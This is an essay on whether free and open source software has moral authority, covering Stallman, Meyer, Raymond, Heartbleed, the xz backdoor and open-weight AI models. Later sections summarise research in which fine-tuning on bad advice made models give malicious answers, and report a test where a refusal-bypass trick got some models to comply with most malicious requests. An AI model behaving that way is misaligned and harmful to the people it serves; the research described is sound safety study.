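Suppose a user reads a restrictive licence and accepts it. Has the developer wronged her? Most people accept proprietary software only because they have seen no other way, according to the GNU Project's *Your Freedom Needs Free Software*. That is probably true of many users, and it makes their consent less meaningful. But it isn't true of a programmer who knows the free alternatives well and buys Photoshop because she prefers it. Stallman says that a person in her position does wrong to herself, because she gives somebody unjust power over her. (He adds that she wrongs others if she promises not to share the program, but that complaint is about sharing, not control.)

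A republican can say that the programmer's consent to the licence doesn't end the seller's domination of her. A man who knowingly takes a job with an employer who can sack him on a whim is still at the employer's mercy. But this shows only that the programmer has given up some freedom, not that the seller has wronged her. People may trade some freedom for things they want more, and she can delete the program next week. Most of us would refuse to enforce a contract in which someone sold himself into slavery, but slavery is total and permanent, unlike a licence for a photo editor.

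A developer might also object that a restricted program takes nothing away from anyone, since it only adds an option that people didn't have before. But an extra option can bring people under somebody's power. A farmer who accepts a loan that the lender can call in at any time gains money, but then has to keep the lender happy. Similarly, a clinic that has kept its records in one program for ten years has a useful tool, but its supplier can double the price. This reply works well where users come to depend on a program over time, but badly for a game that someone plays for an afternoon.

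Premise 5 therefore seems too strong. A more defensible version is that it is unjust to hold such power over people who haven't freely accepted it or can't readily escape it. This still covers many people, including pupils, who don't choose their school's programs, and citizens, who don't choose the tax office's. Stallman argues that public agencies do their computing on behalf of the people and must never let it fall under private control. The objection from consent has little force here, because the citizens whose affairs depend on the software never accepted a licence.

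Still, the four freedoms would go to the tax office, not the taxpayer. Maas argues in *Freedom in the Digital Age* that developers of AI systems in sectors such as healthcare can dominate indirect users as well as direct ones. A hospital with all four freedoms over such a system would depend less on the developer, but its patients would have no more control than before. The hospital could then also change the system in ways the patients would strongly object to.

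### Meyer's defence of proprietary software

Bertrand Meyer, a computer scientist whose company sold programming tools, denies in *The Ethics of Free Software* (2000) that selling proprietary programs is immoral. He complains that the free software movement never seriously explains why people may make a living by selling cauliflowers but not software.

Meyer's comparison of selling software to selling cauliflowers helps Stallman, who accepts selling software but objects to the terms of sale. A greengrocer has no power over a cauliflower after selling it, and the buyer can cook it however she likes or give half to a neighbour. Meyer has a stronger argument when he says that letting customers give copies away would put most software companies out of business. But that objection is about how the four freedoms affect businesses, and it doesn't settle whether users who lack them are under the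 developer's power.

Meyer also asks readers to compare two products. Product F is free software and comes with no warranty. Product P costs $50 and comes only as an executable, but it never crashes or departs from its exact mathematical specification. Its seller promises in writing to refund the price and pay for any damage if it ever does. Meyer would judge P the more ethical product, certainly at $50 and possibly at any price.

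Many people would agree, but Meyer has given P's seller unusually little power. Customers know exactly what the program is supposed to do, and the seller would have to pay damages for breaking the specification. The example suggests that a good contract can partly replace the four freedoms, not that users' control is unimportant. The contract can't replace them fully, because a customer whose needs change still has to ask the seller for a new version. Meyer calls the example hypothetical, and few if any sellers offered such a guarantee.

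Meyer also accuses the movement of losing its sense of proportion, and he seems right. Stallman calls a nonfree program a "yoke", which seems too strong for most photo editors. But Meyer's own ranking of wrongs runs from dropping a paper napkin in a park to murder and invasion, so restrictive licences could still be a minor wrong.

Much of the rest of the article concerns the characters of leading advocates, including Eric Raymond's enthusiasm for guns. A reply on a Debian mailing list (2000) objected to these personal attacks. Meyer's own opening sections support the objection, because in them he says that bad people can defend good causes.

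### A duty owed only to recipients

Even if every premise were true, the argument wouldn't require anyone to publish a program. The premises explain why Stallman thinks private use wrongs no one, because people who have no copy of a program are not under its developer's power in the way its users are. A doctor need not accept everyone who asks, but she must not deceive the patients she does accept. Similarly, a developer's duty is to the program's users, and he can fulfill it by distributing nothing.

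This implies, oddly, that a programmer who gives away a useful proprietary program does wrong, while one who writes an equally useful program and never releases it does not. Yet the first has helped more people. The control argument can explain the difference, because only the first programmer has gained power over users. An argument from the benefits of software has more trouble explaining it, and Stallman argued largely from costs and benefits in an earlier essay. The consequence is also hard to reconcile with the duty to share that he drew from the golden rule in the GNU Manifesto. He may have narrowed that duty later, or meant it to cover only programs he had received from others.

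The claim that private use wrongs no one is also too broad. A landlord might write a program to choose his tenants and run it only on his own computer. He distributes nothing, so he owes nobody the four freedoms. But the applicants he turns down may have a serious complaint about how he used the program. Chopra and Dexter want transparency wherever code governs people, which would plausibly include these applicants. That would give the landlord a reason to show them the rules he applied, but not to publish a working copy of the program.

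Users' right to control the programs they run also cannot oblige a laboratory to release weights it has kept to itself. If the laboratory owes people the weights, it must be for another reason, such as what they lose without them or how much they already depend on its servers.

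## The argument that restricting copies harms society

A laboratory that keeps a useful model to itself leaves other people worse off than they could have been, even if it has no power over them. Stallman's essay *Why Software Should Be Free* (1991, 1992) bases an argument for free software on this kind of loss. He proposes to judge the ownership of programs by weighing its benefits and harms to society as a whole, counting individual freedom as well as material goods. He concludes that programmers have a duty to encourage others to share, study and improve the software they write.

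This argument covers more cases than the argument from users' control, which implies duties only to people who receive a copy. Stallman says that the method of restriction doesn't matter, because copyright, encryption and copy protection all do harm if they succeed in preventing use. By that reasoning, a company that offers its model only through its own servers does harm to the extent that people go without it, and a company that lets no outsider use its model does more harm. The argument therefore doesn't obviously support Stallman's view that private use wrongs nobody.

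### Toll booths on every corner

Stallman argues that a proprietary program should be compared with the same program without restrictions. Defenders of proprietary software often compare it only with no program at all, and naturally prefer the program. He treats writing a program and restricting its use as separate activities and asks how each affects society. If the writing helps people and the restrictions hurt them, he concludes, society should drop the restrictions and pay programmers in some other way.

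Stallman compares proprietary software to a road system with a toll booth at every street corner. The booths would raise money for the roads from the people who drive on them, but they would also stop traffic all day, cost money to build and run, and in a poor country keep many citizens off the roads. The public has to pay for its roads either way, so it gets more for its money without the booths. He claims only that tolls are a wasteful way to raise money, not that a toll road is worse than no road.

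The argument fits software better than roads in one respect, because an extra copy of a text editor doesn't slow anyone down the way an extra car does. A toll may therefore do some good on a crowded street. Stallman addresses congestion in a footnote, saying that a gasoline tax would discourage driving better than toll booths. The comparison is less helpful on funding, since governments can pay for roads out of taxes, but it isn't obvious who would pay for programs.

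### What restrictions waste

Stallman assumes that the program already exists and that somebody has paid for its development. He then describes three material harms, each accompanied by a harm to people's attitudes.

Restricting copies means that fewer people use a program. A licence fee costs society nothing in itself, because it only moves money from one person to another. But when somebody decides that the program isn't worth the fee, that person goes without and nobody gains, because another copy would have cost almost nothing. With a physical good such as a chair, going without at least saves the materials. Restricting copies also harms relations between neighbours. Stallman thinks that if you and your neighbour could both use a program, you should want an arrangement that lets you both have it, but a typical licence makes you promise not to share it. People who make this promise justify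 it by caring less about their neighbours, and people who share anyway often feel guilty.

Users can't adapt the program either. A friend of Stallman's spent six months at a bank writing a program similar to one already on the market. She believed the existing one would have been easy to adapt, and the bank would have paid for the source code, but the owner kept it secret. Stallman thinks people who can't fix their own tools become resigned and discouraged, as they would in a house where they weren't allowed to move the furniture.

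Other programmers also can't learn from the program or build on it. Successive programmers once added features to the same program for as long as twenty years and reused parts of it in new programs. Stallman had met bright computer science students who had never seen the source code of a large program. Such restrictions damage scientific cooperation, which he says was once strong enough to survive war. When Japanese oceanographers abandoned a laboratory on a Pacific island, they preserved their work for the invading US Marines and left a note asking them to look after it.

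The material harms are easy to believe in, but Stallman offers only anecdotes for the harms to attitudes. He admits that the material waste has a limit. Even if restrictions waste nearly all of a program's value, society loses at most the effort of writing it, and a program that sells at a profit probably does some good. He therefore needs the harm to attitudes to conclude that proprietary software can do unlimited damage. Someone who doubts that buying a text editor makes people worse neighbours can still agree that a free one would be better.

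The duty to share with one's neighbour is also narrow. In *Why Software Should Not Have Owners*, Stallman says that it would be wrong to refuse a friend a copy of a program, and that people should avoid proprietary programs so as not to face that choice. This duty falls on users, not developers, and it hardly applies to hosted models, because a subscriber has no copy to give. It also depends on the neighbour's purpose being harmless, since most people would refuse to lend a ladder to a neighbour who planned to use it for a burglary.

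Restricting models causes the same three kinds of material loss. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) list benefits of open weights that include use without an internet connection, adaptation to languages that large developers neglect, and research that builds on existing models. The toll also has a rough counterpart in the price of closed models. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied a service through which companies buy access to many models, and found that closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average. Competition among companies that run the same open model pushes its price towards the cost of the computing. Much of the difference may therefore be a toll, although some closed models may also cost more to run.

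Nagle and Yue estimate that customers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching from closed models to open ones that were cheaper and scored better on tests. But most of that sum is what Stallman would call a transfer, because the extra money customers spent went to the companies selling closed models. Society loses the work that people would have done with a cheaper model but didn't, which the $24.8 billion doesn't measure. Closed models also handled about 80 percent of the traffic despite their higher prices, so buyers evidently cared about more than price and test scores.

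### Who would pay for the writing

A milder version of Gates's prediction is that people would write less software if nobody could own it. Stallman agrees this would happen at first, but he thinks the software would be more useful, so users might be no worse off overall. Programmers would waste less time writing the same thing twice, and society might need fewer of them, just as it needs fewer farmers than it did in 1900.

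Stallman thinks society could get more software than this without owners, if it wanted more. Many people enjoy programming enough to do it for an ordinary income, and he points out that in the 1970s journalists wrote about computer addicts who spent a hundred dollars a week on their habit. Hardware makers need software for their machines, universities can write it with government grants, and programmers can sell support or custom improvements. Stallman earned his living from custom improvements for years. In the early 1990s, Intel, Motorola and other companies jointly paid for work on the GNU C compiler, a free program that translates source code into executables.

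The record since then mostly supports him. According to the news site The Stack, researchers from Harvard and Toronto estimated in 2024 that open source software was worth up to $8.8 trillion to its users. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* gives their range as $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion, and puts the cost of recreating the widely used programs at about $4.2 billion. The value is so much larger than the cost because many firms can use a program that somebody has written once. But these figures don't show that people would have written every useful proprietary program on open source terms.

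The objection is stronger for models, because enjoyment of the work won't pay for training them. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Stallman's other answer, that institutions may pay for their own reasons, holds up better. Quartz (2026) reported in April that Meta would keep its first Muse Spark model proprietary. In October, Meta released the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Lambert (2026) writes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without that release and one by the American company Reflection, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been ahead of the best Western one.

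Companies have commercial reasons to give models away, such as attracting users, setting a technical standard and undercutting a competitor's product (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). But a company can change its mind about them, as Meta did twice. A duty to publish every model would also cut the income of developers that rely on selling access, and some of them might then train smaller models or none. Stallman's analysis doesn't show how large that loss would be, because it considers a program that already exists.

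### Putting numbers on the argument

Stallman says that users' interests count as much as those of the author or the author's employer. He doesn't try to prove this and writes for people who accept it. But if everyone's interests count equally, so do the interests of people who never use the program but might be harmed by someone else's use of it.

Suppose a thousand people value a copy of a program at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $100, and that copies cost nothing to make. An owner who charges everyone the same price earns the most by charging $50, and 500 people buy. The other 500, who value a copy at $25 on average, go without, so society loses 500 × $25 = $12,500 of value. The $25,000 that the buyers pay is not a loss to society, because the owner receives it.

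Now suppose that one copy in a thousand, on average, causes *H* dollars of harm to outsiders. Free copying adds 500 users and $12,500 of value, but it also adds expected harm of 500 × *H*/1,000, or *H*/2. If *H* exceeds $25,000, the added harm is greater than the added value, and society is better off when the owner charges for copies, even though the owner does so only to make money.

The same numbers show when nobody should have the program. With free copying, it is worth $50,000 to its users and its expected harm is *H*. At a price of $50, it is worth $37,500 to them and its expected harm is *H*/2. The table gives value minus expected harm.

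| Harm *H* | Free copying | Price of $50 | No copies | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50,000 | $37,500 | $0 | Free copying |
| $10,000 | $40,000 | $32,500 | $0 | Free copying |
| $40,000 | $10,000 | $17,500 | $0 | Price of $50 |
| $80,000 | −$30,000 | −$2,500 | $0 | No copies |

The example measures the value of a copy by what people would pay for it, so a poor student's need counts for little. It assumes that the program already exists, so the price doesn't affect whether anyone writes it. It also assumes that the harm would not have happened anyway, and that people who would pay $50 are as likely to misuse the program as people who wouldn't. It leaves out the value of adapting the program and learning from it, which would favour free copying, and the possibility that someone could adapt it to do more damage.

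The result depends heavily on the assumption about who misuses the program. On average, one of the thousand people does harm, and the price has an even chance of keeping him from getting a copy. If he is a professional thief who values a copy at $90, he buys it anyway, and free copying adds no harm. If he is a bored teenager who would never pay, free copying adds the whole of *H*, and the added harm cancels the benefit once *H* reaches $12,500.

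Even when a price does some good, it is unlikely to be the right one. Ideally, each user would pay the expected harm from one copy, which is $10 when *H* is $10,000 and $40 when *H* is $40,000. An owner who ignores harm to outsiders charges $50 in both cases. O'Reilly's textbook section *17.4 Market Structure and Externalities* gives the general result that a market without full competition may produce either more or less than the best amount of something that harms outsiders.

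### Footnote 3 and Lotus MarketPlace

Before he counts the harms of restriction, Stallman asks the reader to assume that the program's existence and availability are desirable. In a footnote to that assumption, the third in the essay, he acknowledges that someone might regard a particular program as a harmful thing that should not be available at all, and says that "most of what I say does not apply to this case". The assumption and the footnote both appear in the version he dated 24 April 1992, so he didn't add them later in response to worries about AI.

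His example is Lotus MarketPlace, a database on compact disc that the software company Lotus planned to sell with Equifax, a credit reporting agency. The consumer edition, MarketPlace: Households, would have given any business the names, addresses and spending habits of 120 million Americans for $695. According to the magazine Reason, Lotus received some 30,000 letters of complaint. The companies insisted that their privacy safeguards were sufficient but cancelled the product in January 1991, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Lotus and Equifax Dump Consumer Data Project* (1991). The people at risk were mostly the consumers listed on the disc, and a licence that gave every customer the four freedoms would not have protected them.

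The footnote adds that a harmful program is still a poor reason for having owners, because a destructive program should be completely unavailable and an owner only makes it less available. The worked example supports this when *H* is $80,000, since the owner still sells 500 copies and society would be better off with none. But it doesn't when *H* is $40,000, because society is better off with fewer copies and the owner's price happens to achieve that.

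The Lotus case partly counts against Stallman's remark about owners. Lotus and Equifax did make the consumer database completely unavailable, which they could do because they owned it and had not yet shipped it. If people had already been copying the disc freely, 30,000 letters to Lotus would have achieved very little. But the companies gave way only after a public outcry, and Equifax still had the data, so the case shows that an owner can stop a harmful product but doesn't show that owners usually will.

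### When the program is a harmful model

The cost-benefit argument depends on the assumption that availability is desirable, so it can't show that a dangerous model should be available. An advocate of release who cites the waste caused by restrictions must first show that the model would do more good than harm if everyone had it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attaches a similar condition when it says that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

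Stallman's footnote deals with things that nobody should have, but a capable model may help millions of people and badly hurt a few. His method still applies to such a model, but the result depends on how large the benefits and harms are. Commey attempts this kind of comparison for four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent of the combinations, early access for selected defenders followed by public release in 31.3 percent, hosted access only in 18.3 percent, and open weights with few restrictions in 6.8 percent. These shares are not probabilities, because Commey chose the ranges for the assumptions himself, and when he widened them the share for hosted access rose to 32.3 percent. His results don't settle which policy to choose, but they do show that a general rule in favour of free copying needs more support once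 misuse is taken into account.

The remark about owners implies that if a model is so destructive that nobody should use it, charging for access is no defence, because an owner who wants revenue will keep selling it. However, Stallman was thinking of owners who sold copies, and they could do little beyond setting a price and some terms. A company that hosts a model keeps control of it after the sale, so it can try to turn away the thief who would happily pay $90 and whom a price alone would not stop.

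Commey argues that a laboratory may restrict a model more than society would want, because restriction protects its revenue, or release it too freely, because misuse harms other people. Governments could change those incentives by making companies pay for harm they could have prevented. This would resemble the gasoline tax Stallman preferred to toll booths, since it would put the charge on the harm itself.

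His comparison also leaves out time, because it assumes that society can choose at any moment between restricting a program and letting everybody copy it. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. In the worked example, suppose that *H* is equally likely to be $0 or $80,000. Immediate free copying is then worth $50,000 minus an expected $40,000 of harm, or $10,000. If the developer tests the program first and releases it only if it proves harmless, there is an even chance of gaining $50,000 or nothing, which is worth $25,000 on average. Testing is therefore worthwhile if it gives the right answer and the delay costs less than $15,000. A printer driver almost certainly hurts no one, so testing it first would only delay its benefits.

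## The argument from quality and security, for code and for models

The best-known practical argument for publishing source code is that it leads to better programs. People who make this argument claim that a restricted program will probably have more faults, and they needn't also claim that it wrongs its users or wastes its value. This became the main public argument for open source in 1998, when a group of programmers decided to say less about freedom.

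### The decision of 1998

In January 1998 Netscape announced it would release the source code of its web browser. Netscape was losing to Microsoft's browser, and Raymond admits in *Helping Netscape Make History* that the company acted partly out of desperation. He and other programmers saw a chance to win over businesses. On 3 February they met in Palo Alto to discuss strategy and chose the name "open source", which Christine Peterson had suggested. According to the Open Source Initiative's history (2006), they wanted to argue on the same "pragmatic, business-case grounds" that had persuaded Netscape, and to use a label without the philosophical and political associations of "free software".

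Raymond disliked the name "free software" because "free" was ambiguous and the term made "a lot of corporate types nervous". He planned to tell executives that open source software was peer-reviewed and therefore more reliable. Six days after the meeting, he changed "free software" to "open source" in his best-known essay. In *The Origins of 'Open Source'* he calls the effort "in effect a marketing campaign". Bruce Perens, who founded the Open Source Initiative with him, soon wanted to restore the older message. By February 1999, Perens (1999) was telling readers in *It's Time to Talk about Free Software Again* that the world had now noticed.

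Raymond's claim about reliability could be true whatever his reasons for making it, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Stallman's. Raymond wrote that open source might triumph "not because cooperation is morally right" but because closed developers couldn't match the skilled time that open communities put into a problem. He added that neither he nor Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux kernel, thought hoarding software was morally wrong.

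If a closed program works better, Raymond's argument gives nobody a reason to refuse it. Stallman says that a pure open source enthusiast would be surprised by such a program and ask for a copy, while a free software activist would turn it down. He also points out that reliability is good only in a program that serves its users. Film and record companies use software to restrict what people can do with films and music, and more reliable software restricts people more effectively.

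### Why many readers might find more faults

*The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (Raymond, 1997) describes how Raymond took over a small program for fetching email, later called fetchmail, and experimented with running the project the way Torvalds ran Linux. He released new versions at least every ten days or so and treated users as fellow developers. He summed up the lesson as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that if enough people test and work on a program, people will quickly find almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone.

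Raymond later explained why this might work. Users who have the source code, and not just the executable, may be able to identify the faulty line instead of only reporting a crash, and the maintainer can then often see the fix quickly. A subtle fault may also have several symptoms, each with several routes back to the cause, so many people tracing different routes are likely to find an easy one.

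They hardly need to talk to each other while they do this. If all 287 people on fetchmail's mailing list had needed to coordinate, 287 × 286/2 = 41,041 pairs would have had to keep in touch. Instead, they could send their reports to Raymond.

As a simplification, suppose each person who reads a piece of code has the same independent chance *p* of noticing a fault. The chance that at least one of *n* readers notices it is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 percent, the chance is 2 percent with two readers, 63 percent with a hundred, and 99 percent with five hundred. But *n* is the number of people who actually read the code, which may be far smaller than the number who could. And *p* may be close to zero for everybody if someone has hidden the fault on purpose.

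Raymond's evidence for the claim is weak. He argues that if it were false, a system as complex as Linux should have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. But Linux may have survived because its contributors were unusually able, and Raymond himself says they were self-selected. Datamation's *Does Heartbleed Disprove Open Source Is Safer* cites the software engineer Robert Glass, who claims that the number of reviewers does not correlate with the number of bugs reported.

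### Heartbleed and the missing readers

OpenSSL is an open source library that many websites use to encrypt their connections. One of its features lets a computer check that a connection is still open by sending a short message along with its length, which the other computer uses to send the message back. The faulty version didn't check that the stated length was correct, so an attacker could send almost nothing, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever was next to the message in the server's memory. That could include passwords and encryption keys. The fix was to discard any message whose stated length was greater than its real length.

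This fault, Heartbleed, was in public code for over two years. An unpaid volunteer wrote it in 2011 and one reviewer approved it. According to Schneier on Security's *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, thousands of large companies used OpenSSL for free, but no one took the time to review the code after its release. Communications of the ACM reported that the project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Steve Marquess, who handled its finances, still thought the saying about eyeballs was valid, but said that visible code doesn't help if nobody has the time or motivation to look at it.

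Raymond's defenders can fairly say that Heartbleed doesn't refute him, because his claim applies only where there are enough readers, and in the calculation above *n* was about two. But that condition makes the claim much less useful to somebody choosing software, who can see that the code is public but usually can't see how many people have read it.

Openness did help once someone examined the code. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues record in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that a Google employee found the fault on 21 March 2014 and that Google repaired its own servers the same day, eleven days before it told the OpenSSL team. A customer of a closed program would normally have had to wait for the supplier to repair it.

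The repair then had to reach everyone else. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that between 24 and 55 percent of the popular sites using encrypted connections were vulnerable at first. Within 48 hours of the public announcement, every vulnerable site among the 500 most popular had installed the repair, but nearly two months later 3 percent of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable. The first attempted attacks came within a day. When the researchers wrote to operators of servers that were still vulnerable, the rate of repair rose by 47 percent, probably because many operators hadn't noticed the problem.

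### The xz backdoor and the hidden fault

The xz backdoor was deliberate. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent about two years gaining the trust of the overworked volunteer who maintained xz, a set of file-compression programs, while fake accounts pressured him. In early 2024, two releases of xz contained code that could probably have let an attacker into many Linux servers.

Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports that he found the backdoor after noticing that remote logins on his test system were using too much processing power. When he timed them, they took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. A careful reader of the public source code might well have missed the cause, because the instructions that activated the backdoor were only in the packaged release files, and most of the backdoor was scrambled and hidden in files that looked like test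 data. Freund, who says he is not a security researcher, traced the delay by watching what the running program did. Few systems beyond pre-release versions of Linux had adopted the two affected releases by then.

Both sides can use this case. The attacker got in because the project accepted help from strangers. But Freund could compare the release files with the public code, find the line that didn't belong and publish his evidence for others to check, within weeks of the first bad release. A customer of a closed program could have noticed the same half-second delay, but could probably only have complained to the supplier. The case gives little support to Raymond's slogan, though, since one person's curiosity about a slow login exposed the backdoor.

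In 2005 Audrey Tang, later Taiwan's first digital minister, ran a programming project called Pugs that let anyone who had sent in one correction change the code directly. About two hundred people joined within a year. Tang argues in *Software Freedom as Civic Care* that Pugs could take this risk because a mistake did little damage and others quickly saw every change. By contrast, xz ran on a vast number of machines, so a mistake could do much more damage, and nobody was reading its test files.

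### Comparing open code with closed code

Two famous cases can't show whether open code is safer on average, but comparisons of many programs suggest that the difference is small. By early 2009, the median share of published security flaws that remained unrepaired was 17.6 percent across eight widely used open source packages and 30.4 percent across nine closed ones, including Windows and Oracle's database. The flaws in the open packages were also slightly less severe, but that difference could easily have been chance. The closed packages varied widely, even within one company. Microsoft had left only 4 percent of the flaws in one version of Office unrepaired, but about two thirds of those in its browser and email program. Each supplier's policy seems to have mattered more than whether the code was public, although none of the open packages had a record as bad as the worst closed ones.

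Such counts include only the flaws that somebody found and published. If openness helps people find flaws, a program that many people read may look worse than one that nobody examines.

Studies that look only at open code don't show that publishing code gets its faults fixed quickly. Ozment and Schechter found that in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security, flaws in the original code had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) found that vulnerabilities were lasting longer, even though open source package communities may have become more active.

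Even good fixes often need later corrections. *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026) examined the Linux kernel, which it describes as the most reviewed codebase in open source. The expected number of follow-up corrections was proportional to the size of the original fix raised to the power 0.7, so a fix ten times as large needed about five times as many on average.

### When better code becomes a duty

Raymond appealed to executives' self-interest, and a company that accepts worse software wrongs nobody if it alone suffers. This changes when the faults harm other people. Most people whose passwords Heartbleed exposed had never heard of OpenSSL and had no say in whether a website used it.

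One could argue for a duty to publish as follows. Anyone who supplies a program on which other people's safety depends owes those people reasonable care. Letting outsiders inspect the code makes the program considerably safer, and the supplier can bear the burden of doing so. Nothing short of publication would work as well, so the supplier ought to publish the code.

The first premise is hard to deny for a program that controls an insulin pump but has little force for an offline chess program. The second is an empirical claim, and the evidence suggests that publication helps when competent people read the code. The third is the weakest, because a maker of insulin pumps could pay several independent firms to examine its code. Ten paid experts may find more flaws than ten thousand people who could read the code but don't. The case for publication is stronger where the public has reason to distrust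 the supplier's choice of experts or the supplier has a history of ignoring experts' reports.

This duty covers some cases that the argument from users' control does not. It is owed to everyone a fault might hurt, including people who have no copy of the program, so it can apply to code that a company runs only on its own servers. But it is also easier to satisfy, because it gives outsiders a reason to see the code and report faults, and perhaps to repair their own copies, but no general right to sell changed versions.

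Responsibility for checking code also falls on more people than the supplier. Publishing code doesn't mean anyone has inspected it. The companies that relied on OpenSSL had access to its code and plenty of engineers, and they arguably had a duty to read the code or pay someone who would. After Heartbleed, an industry fund called the Core Infrastructure Initiative invested in OpenSSL, and *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* reports that things then improved.

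### Looking for a fault in a model

Raymond's argument depends on outsiders reading the program, finding a fault, repairing it and sending the repair back. Each of these steps is harder with a trained model.

People who download a model can't read its weights as they would read code, but they can run the model as often as they like and record what happens inside it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes what this allows. Outsiders who study a closed model mostly have to work from the text it produces, and only some providers also reveal the probability the model assigned to each output. With open weights, researchers can see all these probabilities and the model's internal states, which is enough to evaluate models, compare them and answer many questions about how they work. To find out how particular training data affected a model, researchers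 often also need the data or copies of the model saved earlier in training.

Locating the fault is usually harder still. Heartbleed came from one missing check, and anyone who saw the right lines could understand it. When a model gives the wrong dose for a particular medicine, there is normally no equivalent line to find. The error may depend on many weights, most of which also affect other answers. In Raymond's terms, outsiders are back to reporting symptoms, though in far more detail than users of a hosted model can.

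Researchers who have a model's weights can sometimes trace bad behaviour to a pattern in its internal activity and remove most of it. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned open-weight models on narrow collections of bad advice, such as harmful medical answers. The models then began to give malicious or dangerous answers on unrelated subjects, in some cases about 40 percent of the time. This happened even in a model with half a billion weights. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the same group compared the internal activity of a 14-billion-weight model during good and bad answers and extracted a single pattern that distinguished them. When they removed this pattern from other versions of the model, which they had trained on different data, most of the bad behaviour disappeared.

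That is close to finding the faulty line, and nobody could have done it through an ordinary chat service. But the researchers had planted the fault themselves and knew what to look for. Finding an unsuspected fault would be much harder, and harder still if someone had hidden it as carefully as the xz backdoor.

### Repairing a model and sharing the repair

Fine-tuning can often correct the behaviour that a user dislikes. The difficulty is knowing what else it has changed. A programmer who adds a length check can read the new line and work out its effects, at least roughly. Somebody who fine-tunes a model to give correct doses has to test it again on other subjects, and the experiments with bad medical advice show how far the effects of narrow training can spread. (The record of the Linux kernel is a reminder that programmers also misjudge their repairs.)

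Users can also alter a model without retraining it. Tang describes DwarfStar 4, a system that runs on a small computer at home. Users mark answers as good or bad, and within minutes the system produces an adjustment that steers the model towards the good ones. If the adjustment doesn't work, they can undo it as they would a patch. People can therefore repair their own copy of a model, while users of a hosted model can make such repairs only as far as the provider allows.

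Repairs from different people are harder to combine in a model than in a program. If one programmer corrects the printing code and another corrects the spelling checker, a maintainer can usually merge both corrections into one program. Two people who fine-tune the same model may change many of the same weights in different directions. They can average the results or apply one change after the other, but nobody can tell by inspecting the weights whether both corrections survived. Improvements to a model therefore tend to produce a growing number of separate versions, rather than accumulating in one shared version as improvements to Linux do.

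Developers do get knowledge back. They can't easily merge a stranger's fine-tuned weights into their next model, but they can use the examples that exposed a fault or copy the method that corrected it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says in its second update that developers of closed models frequently adopt techniques that others worked out on open ones. This benefit is substantial, and it resembles scientists building on published results more than programmers sharing patches.

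Finally, a corrected model doesn't replace the copies that people have already downloaded. The same is true of programs, and some sites left the Heartbleed bug unpatched. But those sites had a strong reason to install the fix, because the bug exposed their own secrets. If a model's fault is that it helps people harm others, those who want that help will keep the old version. The provider of a hosted model can replace it for everyone at once, so on this point the argument from security favours hosting.

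### Research and defence with open weights

For models, the strongest part of the argument is that open weights let people study them. Tse and colleagues point out that some research on alignment and models' internal workings requires direct access to the weights. Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims about safety. Because a downloaded copy stays the same, another team can repeat an experiment on the same model years later, which may be impossible with a hosted model that the provider has altered or withdrawn.

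Open weights also help outside auditors, though many audits can be done without them. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting past refusals, the most secure of these models complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. The wider evaluation included American models that are available only through their providers' servers, so testers can measure such behaviour without the weights. But an auditor who has the weights doesn't depend on an account that the provider could close, and can look for the causes of failures as well as count them.

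Developers who publish weights don't always welcome audits. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), some major developers of open-weight models don't consistently promise not to take legal action against people who test their safeguards in good faith, and some put legal or technical obstacles in their way. An audit also doesn't oblige anyone to act on its findings. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, accept that open models allow outside scrutiny but warn that openness alone does not guarantee accountability.

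Downloadable models can help people defend computer systems when they can't share their data. A hospital may not be allowed to send its private code or patient records to another company, but its security staff can run an open-weight model on the hospital's machines to look for flaws. Tang mentions people building assistants on their laptops to help maintainers of free software sort through incoming reports. These maintainers may need the help, since automated tools also send them false alarms. The maintainer of curl, a data-transfer program with more than twenty billion installations, had to stop and answer one.

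None of this shows that developers should publish every model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that open weights make safety research easier, but that some models might enable acute misuse if their weights are released, even with safeguards. The research on bad advice used models far smaller than the leading ones. If most safety research can also use smaller models, the need for it justifies releasing many models, but not the most capable ones.

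A large model may fail in ways that a small one does not, so people outside the company need to examine large models too. A developer could partly meet this need by sharing the weights confidentially with selected researchers, but it might leave out those most likely to embarrass it. With open source code, Google could find Heartbleed without OpenSSL's permission, and Freund could trace slow logins to the xz backdoor without asking Jia Tan.

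## Does the authority rest on software freedom? Cases that tell the grounds apart

When a programmer publishes a useful program under a free licence, its users gain control over it, more people benefit from it, strangers can look for its faults, and she has given something away. People may praise her for any of these reasons, and we can tell which ones matter to them only by looking at cases where some are present and others are missing.

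The six cases below help distinguish four possible grounds for open source's moral authority, which are control, social benefit, quality and generosity. The table shows how people who cared about only one of these would judge the developer or manufacturer in each case. People who care only about generosity can be grateful but have no grounds to complain, because nobody has a right to a gift.

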